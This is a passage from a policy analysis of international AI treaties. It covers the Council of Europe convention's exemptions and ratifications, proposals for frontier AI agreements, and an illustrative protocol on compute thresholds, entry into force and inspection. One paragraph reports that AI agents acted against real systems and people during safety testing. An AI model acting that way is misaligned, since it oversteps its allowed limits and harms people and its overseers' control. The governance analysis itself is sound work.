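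Because of the word "maintain", a government with adequate laws may not have to do anything new. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention is not intended to create new human rights, and existing legislation or administrative measures can satisfy it. The convention is probably shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for most of its likely members.

Each party must also set up or designate an independent body to oversee domestic compliance. Within two years of joining, each party must report to a conference of the parties. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention but cannot issue binding decisions.

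Two of the three exemptions in Article 3 concern defence and security. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national security exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, so a private company working for an intelligence service could be exempt. If that company sells the same system to hospitals, the convention covers that use.

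The third exemption, for research and development, probably matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the convention's duties would therefore not apply to a laboratory that trained a very dangerous model in a sealed data centre.

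The convention may, however, cover tests that go wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed cases of AI agents acting against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A test of that kind could well interfere with someone's privacy or property, which would bring it within the convention. But nobody would know that the convention applied until the test had escaped its limits, so it would be a weak safeguard against such escapes.

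### One ratification of the five required

Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

As of October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

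| Group | Could sign | Had signed | Had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-members that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| The European Union itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It counts as one of the five ratifications needed for entry into force but is not a member state of the Council, so four more are needed, including three from members. Because the EU signed on behalf of its own 27 states, those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay, which have all signed, would be enough, so the convention can enter into force without ratification by any state that has a leading AI developer.

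Other sources give different figures. Rotenberg counted 37 signatories in January 2025 by adding the EU's 27 states to the ten others that had signed. That is a defensible count of the countries the convention would reach, but it can't be compared with the number of ratifications required. A more serious error appears in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), which reported that the convention had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would take effect that November. The register shows that neither the United Kingdom nor Norway had ratified even a year later, and it does not list France at all.

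Five ratifications is a low requirement, so the delay needs explaining. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, in an analysis summarised by Portfolio, calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI but does not have to change its laws until it ratifies. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal review and new national rules. It would also start the work of the conference of the parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about what members should do.

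The second reason seems weaker than the first, since the conference can only make recommendations. A simpler explanation may be that parliaments have no reason to hurry when a treaty requires very little, as with the Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. Even the EU, which already had its own AI law, took 20 months to ratify after signing.

Membership is a separate problem. The convention is open to the Council's members, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations. Seven of those states are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others are Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. Schwab and colleagues point out that this group included no country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the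 text was finished.

Any other state needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only once the convention is in force. The invitation requires the consent of every party and a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers, where the Council's member governments vote. China therefore cannot join yet, and any party could later block its invitation.

### The choice over private companies

Most frontier models come from private companies, but during the negotiations the United States and some of its allies wanted the convention to cover only the public sector. The compromise in Article 3 applies the full convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create.

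By October 2026 the register held three declarations. Norway and the EU apply the convention to private companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories can still make their declarations when they ratify.

Rotenberg writes that parties "may opt" to be directly bound with regard to private companies. Other commentators call this choice an opt-in, but it is quite different from an opt-in protocol.

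| | Declaration on private companies | Opt-in protocol |
|---|---|---|
| How a state accepts the stronger duty | It makes a declaration when signing or ratifying the convention | It ratifies a separate treaty |
| What it owes if it does not | It must still address the risks from private companies, by other means | Nothing under the protocol |
| When the duty takes effect | When the convention takes effect for that state | When the protocol has enough ratifications and the state has joined |
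| How it can change its mind | It makes a new declaration at any time | It follows the protocol's withdrawal rules |

A state that chooses other measures still has a binding duty, but the duty is rather undemanding. The Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary and administrative measures and says that states do not necessarily need new legislation. A government could perhaps satisfy the duty by agreeing a code of conduct with its AI companies. The report says these governments are expected to develop their approaches over time, but the convention sets no date.

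The stronger choice can also be weakened, because the EU's declaration relies on the AI Act, which the EU can amend without asking the other parties. If the EU relaxed the Act's rules for advanced models, the other parties could argue that it no longer met the convention's principles, but those principles are too general to settle whether a particular safety test is required. A protocol that specified the test would give them a much clearer case.

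### Could states attach a frontier AI protocol?

The convention has no article on protocols, unlike the ozone and biodiversity conventions. According to its preamble, the convention "may be supplemented by further instruments" on specific issues, and Article 23 requires the parties to consult on its "possible supplementation". Neither passage sets out how to adopt a protocol or who may join one.

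The Council of Europe's practice suggests that this is not a serious obstacle. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime has a very similar clause and no article on protocols either, yet states have added two, including one from 2003 on racist and xenophobic material online. The United States joined the convention but stayed out of that protocol because of its constitutional protection of speech, as the opt-in design is meant to allow. The Council still adds protocols to its older treaties. UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026) reported that the EU and eight member states signed one on confiscating criminal assets in October 2026.

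Amending the convention would be much harder. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. According to the explanatory report, this procedure is mainly for minor and technical changes, and major ones are expected to be made through "amending protocols". These rewrite the convention itself, so they are not opt-in protocols. The Council adopted one for its data protection convention in 2018. To enter into force, it needed ratification by every party or, after five years, by 38 of them. It still had too few ratifications when the five years ended in October 2023.

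A separate protocol on frontier AI is therefore legally possible. The drafters would have to state expressly that it covered models still in development, since the convention leaves out most research. They would also need to connect it to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, because the explanatory report confines the convention to the Council's mandate. That connection is not difficult to make for a technology that might kill people, since governments already have a duty to protect life. National defence would be harder to cover, because the Council's founding statute excludes it.

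The forum would suit some duties better than others. A protocol on reporting serious incidents, or on independent tests before a model is released, could begin with European states and be useful to them even if no others joined. A cap on the size of training runs would have military consequences and would need China to take part. China could join only with the unanimous consent of the parties, unless the drafters opened the protocol to outsiders. The United States has signed the convention but has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which adopts the Council's treaties, and it might not welcome a limit on its companies drafted by 46 European governments.

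### Two proposals for a framework with protocols

Several researchers have instead proposed starting with a new treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, suggests a framework to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks, and make decisions about AI's development that people everywhere can accept as legitimate. It lists nine potential protocols. The most urgent one is on global public safety, and the paper suggests that a core group of states could adopt it first.

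Starting with a core group avoids the long wait between framework and protocol seen in the climate and biodiversity regimes. But if the group acts before the framework exists, it has no conference or secretariat and must create them in the protocol. It also has to decide whether states that join later may reopen the terms. Countries that had no say in a safety protocol may see it as an attempt to keep powerful AI for those who already have it. A framework that promised them a share of the benefits could help, although the core group would have less reason to provide those benefits once it had its protocol.

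Villalobos and Maas, who favour a hybrid treaty, are more concerned with what happens after the first treaty. Their timetable of protocols would make it harder for governments to sign a vague convention and then forget about it. It would help less with the Council of Europe's problem, which is that governments have not ratified the finished text.

The two approaches also differ in which states must agree first. The hybrid depends on duties that a broad membership already accepts, so the first treaty would probably be modest. The core group could begin with demanding duties, but they would bind fewer states.

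### Proposals that put the limits in the main treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes setting the main obligations at the start rather than leaving them for later. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also ban research that could make dangerous systems possible with less computing power.

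The proposed limit is very strict. Schwab and colleagues note that a 2025 California law treats a model as "frontier" when its training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, or about 20 times the cap. A low cap leaves room for researchers to find more efficient methods, but the leading states would have to give up a great deal to join.

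The coalition would begin with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They argue that a weaker limit would be easier to adopt but would not prevent the disaster they expect. Readers who think that disaster unlikely will consider the cap absurdly expensive, and changing the treaty's structure cannot resolve that disagreement.

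*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a more gradual approach. A treaty would set a compute threshold, and developers could go beyond it only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

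They call this a "conditional" treaty, but the condition applies to the pause, not to the treaty's entry into force. Suppose the treaty took effect in 2029 and the institutes first found an unacceptable risk in 2031. Developers would have to undergo audits from 2029 but could keep training until the institutes ordered them to stop. A government that doubts the danger might accept this more readily than an immediate ban, because it would expect the pause never to happen.

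The treaty would then depend on the institutes, and existing ones are poorly placed to enforce it. Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, none legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. To ratify the treaty, most of these jurisdictions would have to create powers that they have so far chosen not to create. The survey does not cover the United States or China, whose institutes would have to stop the largest companies.

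### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments rather than companies. It would set standards for how states regulate civilian AI and certify the states that met them. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

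This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, including their exemption for non-parties that complied, because the restrictions depend on a country's conduct. It would also put more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. But the import ban would face the problem that defeated Montreal's planned ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Customs officers cannot tell if a shirt's maker used AI for tasks such as design or delivery scheduling. As AI spreads, the ban would either cover nearly all trade or need so many exceptions that outsiders could tolerate it. The chip restriction looks more practical, because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

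One of the proposal's models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with weaknesses. The FATF isn't based on a treaty, so it could start work without ratifications, yet listed countries still take it seriously. According to UA.News, Monaco was trying to get off the list when it became one of the first signatories of the Council of Europe's new protocol on criminal assets. The timing doesn't prove that the list led Monaco to sign, but it suggests that an outside certifier can make a protocol more attractive. An AI certifier could also start informally, though a government could then abandon its promises without breaching a treaty.

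### The missing entry-into-force conditions

| Proposal | What the main agreement fixes | What comes later or separately | Who would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Shared aims and institutions | Nine potential protocols, with public safety most urgent | A core group |
| Villalobos and Maas | Duties that states already accept, institutions and a timetable | Protocols on the contested subjects | A broad membership |
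| Scher and colleagues | Caps on training, limits on research and tracking of chips | No separate protocol | The United States and China |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold, audits and a power to pause | The decision to pause | States with capable safety institutes |
| Trager and colleagues | Standards and an organisation to certify states | Trade restrictions by certified states | States with large markets or control over chips |

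None of the five appears to set a minimum number of ratifications, a minimum share of computing power or a list of states that must ratify before the agreement takes effect. Finke's 2026 study has the same gap because he assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined.

Part of the reason is that these researchers were mainly asking what rules would make AI safer, and a ratification threshold seems like a legal detail by comparison, even though it determines which states have a veto. If Scher and colleagues' agreement required both the United States and China to ratify, either could stop it from taking effect. If it required any 60 states, it could take effect among countries that own hardly any advanced chips. If it started with a core group, the first members could be bound before the rivals they worry about. Drafters have to choose among these problems, and their choice may decide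 whether a government that likes the rules is willing to ratify.

### Red lines and the UN Dialogue

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and scientists, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used to do, with strong enforcement. Their examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. The call is not a draft treaty, so it does not specify whether the red lines would go in a framework treaty or a protocol, or who would have to ratify it.

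National law offers more support for red lines on how people use AI than for red lines on what AI systems can do. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions addressed uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. Governments that already ban certain kinds of surveillance could accept an international ban on them without much new legislation. A ban on systems with a particular capability would require more of them, and someone would have to test for that capability before the system caused harm. Only 22% of the provisions in the survey were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps at home before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

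In late 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

The nuclear treaty offers a model for the condition that the researchers left out. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. The drafters had named the states they considered indispensable and let the treaty start without the others. This was easier because the three named states had written most of the treaty and were allowed to keep their weapons. The leading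 AI states would have to give up much more under a treaty that required them to stop training larger models.

The United Nations has a forum where governments can discuss such ideas, but the forum has no power to adopt them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited it to non-military matters. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions, but unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, it has no mandate to prepare an instrument of any kind. The same resolution set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on the risks and effects of AI.

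The panel may prove more useful than the Dialogue to treaty drafters. It could inform a later protocol much as EMEP's data informed the Oslo sulphur targets. But EMEP measured pollution directly, whereas the AI panel assesses existing research and cannot inspect a data centre or require a company to hand over its test results.

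## A worked design for a frontier AI protocol

The following protocol is an illustration that no government has proposed. Its parent treaty, a framework convention on AI open to every state, does not exist either. Suppose states adopt the protocol in June 2027. It requires reports and outside evaluation before the largest training runs, and it lets the parties agree on limits for those runs. Reporting starts after ten states ratify, but the limits are not binding until both the United States and China have joined.

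### Which training runs the protocol covers

> Article 1. This Protocol applies to every training run that uses more computation than the figure in Annex A, initially 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes linked runs and any computation that improves a model after its initial training.

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and it requires thousands of expensive chips. Other measures are harder to use in a treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, there is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data, and even campaigners who want a threshold based partly on capabilities admit that capabilities are hard to predict.

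International proposals set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for models classed as a systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶. Article 1 uses the highest figure, 10²⁶, because few companies train on that scale and smaller runs are much easier to hide. But a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

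Researchers disagree about whether to count computation used after a model's initial training. If the protocol left it out, a developer could avoid reporting by shortening the initial training and doing more of the work afterwards. The words "linked runs" stop a developer from splitting one large run into two that each fall below the threshold.

### Reports and tests

> Article 2. The Party that hosts the computers and the Party where the developer has its headquarters shall report a covered run at least 60 days before it starts. Before the run starts, an outside evaluator shall test the developer's most capable existing model and inspect its security. The evaluator shall test the new model during training and again before release. Each Party shall report its largest past run when it joins.

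Before a model is trained, an evaluator can test the previous model, check whether thieves could steal the new one, and agree with the developer on when to pause training for tests. The protocol requires both the host state and the developer's home state to report a training run, so it would cover an American company's run in the United Arab Emirates if either country had joined.

Drafters could go further and forbid a run unless the evaluator approves it, but that is risky given the state of the science. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can alter the results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, although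 one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model might answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Others, including Miotti and Wasil, would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe.

Article 2 therefore requires tests and reports, but each government still decides whether the run goes ahead. This is a weak duty. Its main effect would be that the other parties would know if a government allowed a run after alarming results.

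The evaluator could be a government institute, a private company or a new international body. Rival governments would doubt each other's institutes, a company that depends on the developer for income would have a reason to be lenient, and an international body would take years to build. As a reasonable compromise, the parties could approve a list of evaluators in advance and have developers pay the fees into a common fund. The parties would see the test results, the size of the run and its location, but not the model or its code.

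### A ceiling on training runs

> Article 3. No Party shall allow a training run above the ceiling in Annex B. The initial ceiling is twice the computation of the largest run that any Party has reported.

Scher and colleagues would set a cap far below what companies already use, which the leading states would find very hard to accept. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest tiers, with ordinary regulation for some models, an international laboratory for the riskiest permitted ones, and a ban on those nobody can yet make safe. Tiers fit the risk better than a single cap, but governments would first have to agree who controls the laboratory and how to tell the tiers apart.

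The ceiling in Article 3 starts above the largest existing training run, so no company has to abandon a model it has already trained. Because that ceiling depends on the run sizes governments report, a government might exaggerate a past run to raise it, and evaluators would need to check the developer's records.

The ceiling would require almost nothing at first, but it would soon limit training runs if nobody raised it. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grew at the same rate, they would reach the ceiling about seven months after the run that set it. The leading states would then have to decide whether to accept real restraint, with much better information than they had at the start.

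### How many states, and which ones

> Article 4. The Protocol, except Article 3, enters into force thirty days after the tenth ratification. Article 3 enters into force thirty days after the United States and China have both ratified.

Drafters might prefer to make entry into force depend on a share of the world's AI computing power, much as Kyoto's drafters did with emissions. As under Kyoto, a state with a large enough share could then block the protocol by staying out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examines where the largest AI clusters are. Epoch AI summarises its results as about 75% of computing power in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. On those figures, states could not meet any condition above 25% without the United States, or any above 85% without China.

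Newer figures change the limits to 28% for the United States and about 90% for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 database that uses customs records and domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

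Suppose a drafter in 2025 had chosen a condition of 86%, just enough to require China. On the 2026 figures, other states could meet it without China. To require China again, the condition would have to rise above 90%, say to 91%. But the United States and China have only 82% between them, so states with half of the remaining 18% would also have to ratify. Any group of smaller states with more than 9% could then block the protocol, just as China could.

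#### Location, ownership and headquarters

The protocol would also have to specify which country a chip counts towards. According to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese company ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Those chips would count towards Malaysia if the protocol went by location, China if it went by the developer's headquarters, and the cloud partner's home country if it went by ownership.

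| Basis for the shares | United States | China | Highest condition without the United States | Highest condition without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 25% | 85% |
| Destination of chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | 5% | At most 29% | 95% |
| Developer's headquarters | Nearly all, together with China | Nearly all, together with the United States | Depends on the split | Depends on the split |

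The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a related estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. The US share would be higher if it included other American owners. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and cloud computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total was then about 20 million, so the median would raise China's share from roughly 5% to 8%, and the upper estimate to 13%. A treaty could hardly give China credit for chips imported in breach of American law, but those chips can still train models.

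Counting by headquarters comes closest to measuring who builds frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose adverts and recommend content. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, so any condition above a few per cent would require at least one of the two countries to join. A state that hosts large data centres for foreign companies would count for almost nothing and might object. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is planning a five-gigawatt campus with American partners.

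Whether the protocol's condition can be met without China also depends on the unit it counts. China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so its share of computing power is only about 10%. If the protocol counted chips, any condition above about 82% could not be met without China. If it counted computing power, the condition would have to be above about 90%.

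#### The baseline date

Older data give the United States a smaller share. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Other countries could therefore have met a 30% condition without the United States in 2024, but not in early 2026.

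Because the world's AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year, about 70% of it is always less than a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower growth rate for sales since 2024, about 2.5 times a year, which would still put the figure at 60%. Shares fixed at adoption in June 2027 would be a poor measure of who owned the computing power by the time a slow parliament had voted.

Drafters could recalculate the shares whenever a state ratified, but governments would then argue over estimates that depend partly on smuggled goods and company secrets. A table of shares in an annex would settle the argument at adoption, but it would rely on old data. Article 4 avoids the choice by naming the two states.

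#### Four possible rules

Suppose that 30 states other than the United States and China ratify, and that together they have 15% of the world's computing power. The table compares four rules, taking the United States' share as 72% and China's as 10%.

| Who ratifies | Combined share | Any 20 states | 20 states with 75% of compute | United States and China by name | Two stages, as in Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
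| The 30 states | 15% | Reporting and limits | Nothing | Nothing | Reporting |
| The 30 and China | 25% | Reporting and limits | Nothing | Nothing | Reporting |
| The 30 and the United States | 87% | Reporting and limits | Reporting and limits | Nothing | Reporting |
| The 30 and both | 97% | Reporting and limits | Reporting and limits | Reporting and limits | Reporting and limits |

The double threshold would bind the United States to the limits while China stayed out. An American government that noticed this would refuse to ratify first. A simple count would do the same to whichever country joined first. The named list protects both, but until both countries have joined, the parties get no reports and no practice in evaluating each other's models.

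The two-stage rule protects both countries and still lets reporting begin. But once one of them has ratified, the other alone decides when the limits start and can ask for concessions, as Russia did over Kyoto. Drafters could reduce that leverage by letting each country withdraw its acceptance of Article 3 if the other has not ratified within three years.

Naming only two countries also assumes that no third will catch up. But each additional country adds another possible veto, as the test-ban treaty's list of 44 shows. It seems better to name two and let them agree later to continue Article 3 only if a new leading state joins.

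Drafters could instead make the limits a separate opt-in protocol. That would suit a government that wants the reports but has doubts about the limits. However, it would require a second round of ratifications just when the limits were becoming urgent. Under Article 4, one ratification therefore covers both stages.

### What the parties can offer

> Article 5. (1) Parties shall ensure that their companies supply chips and cloud computing for covered runs only to developers that comply with Article 2, wherever those developers are. (2) Parties shall not allow a model from a covered run onto their markets unless an approved evaluator has tested it. (3) Once Article 3 is in force, no Party shall stop another Party's developers from renting cloud computing for runs below the ceiling. (4) A fund shall help Parties without frontier developers to use AI.

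Chips are the most obvious incentive, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. China has good reason to want access, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory.

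Paragraph 3 offers cloud computing because a supplier can switch it off if a party breaks the rules, whereas a chip delivered to another country stays there. But Chinese companies can already rent some advanced chips legally, as ByteDance does, so the promise is worth less than it appears. It would be worth more if the United States first restricted rentals by customers from countries outside the protocol, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs such a requirement anyway to enforce its existing policies.

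A serious objection to Article 5 is that the leading states already control most of what it offers. The five American companies own most of the computing power, and Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 60% of it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States has access to all of this without joining anything, and it can offer or refuse chips to other countries whenever it likes. Paragraph 3 would take away one of its means of putting pressure on China. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and many in Washington would see cheap computing for Chinese developers as a way to lose that lead.

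The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could withhold machines, memory and processors from the United States, but they are very unlikely to try because they depend on it for defence and as a customer. Taiwan also raises a legal problem, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object if it ratified the protocol. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and the protocol would need a similar formula to cover TSMC.

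The other states do control their own markets. If the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil all applied paragraph 2, an American company would have a strong reason to let an approved evaluator test its models, whether or not the United States had joined. Montreal's trade rules had a similar exemption for non-parties that complied. Applying the paragraph would carry risks for these countries, since their firms would lose access to the best models if a developer refused, and the United States might retaliate as it did over the shipping charge. A small country acting alone would probably achieve nothing.

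The fund is for states that have no frontier developers and want a share of the gains. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to agree to share wealth, and to keep their promises, if they commit before the wealth arrives. They also note that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, so free access to a chatbot would leave out most of the people it was meant to help. The fund would also have to pay for connections and electricity. Most of the money would have to come from the countries where AI companies make their profits, so the leading states control this incentive too.

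For the United States, the best reason to join is probably something only China can provide, which is restraint that American officials can check.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

> Article 6. Parties shall protect employees who report violations, allow evaluators to interview staff, and declare every data centre that could complete a covered run within a year. Once Article 3 is in force, they shall also admit inspectors to those data centres and register all new AI chips.

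| What inspectors need to find out | What they can do now | What they cannot yet do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a secret data centre exists | Find large ones by satellite | Find small ones |
| Where new chips go | Register output at a few factories, if governments agree | Trace every chip already sold or smuggled |
| What a known data centre is computing | Interview staff, install cameras, protect whistleblowers | Prove it with devices that the operator cannot fool |
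| Whether secret research is making the ceiling easier to evade | Use intelligence and whistleblowers | Rule it out |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements. They expect that inspectors could control a known data centre, as a last resort by cutting its power, and track new chips from the factory. They assess technical feasibility but not legal and commercial objections, which ended the biological weapons protocol. They are most worried about hidden data centres. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

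The size of run that 10,000 H100s could complete shows why the figure in Annex A matters. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of its rated speed, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸.

| Size of training run | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 290 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 29 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 days |

A government could still hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would have to keep thousands of chips and their staff secret for most of a year, or link several hidden sites. It would have to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP for only about three days.

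The 10,000 chips for such a site would stand out in one company's accounts, but they could easily go unnoticed in the world total, where they are about one in every 2,000. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in an Epoch AI dataset, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million owned by identified companies, and they conclude that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. By July 2026, Epoch AI's public tracking covered more than 60 large data centres with about 27% of the world's AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Governments with spy satellites and legal powers could presumably find many more data centres.

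Trade records can expose some of the gaps. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The difference suggests smuggling but does not show where any smuggled chips are.

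*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could learn what a known data centre is doing. It describes six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work if everyone involved was loyal to the government. It will probably be possible to evade the three technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Article 6 follows this division and relies mostly on human sources in the first stage.

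For the second stage, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that international inspectors point their own cameras at the chips, so that nobody can remove, add or alter them unnoticed. The cameras would show which chips were present but not what they were computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If the operator later had to account for a period, it would reveal its declared work, and inspectors could check that the fingerprints matched. The inspectors would not have to see secret data as it passed. But this is a method from a research paper, and it would still have to work against engineers whose government had told them to defeat it.

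Research may be the hardest thing to check, since a team can test many ideas with far less computing power than a frontier training run uses. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready to use and others might prove undesirable. The illustrative protocol therefore does not restrict research, which makes it easier to enforce now but also easier to undermine later as researchers find better ways to develop AI.

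### Fifteen months in AI

AI can advance considerably before even a fast treaty enters into force. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 13 (3.75 doublings) in 15 months, roughly the time between the Montreal Protocol's adoption and its entry into force. AI systems that could complete a day's work when diplomats adopted a protocol would be able to complete more than two and a half weeks' work by the time the first state was bound.

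| Wait | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in total AI computing power, at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| 31 months, about as long as the High Seas Treaty took | 215 times | 22 times |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because trends this steep can slow down. But with doublings every seven months, a 15-month wait would still mean more than a fourfold increase. These figures leave out the time needed to negotiate the text.

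> Article 7. Each state shall apply Article 2 provisionally from the day it signs, as far as its existing law allows, unless it declares otherwise.

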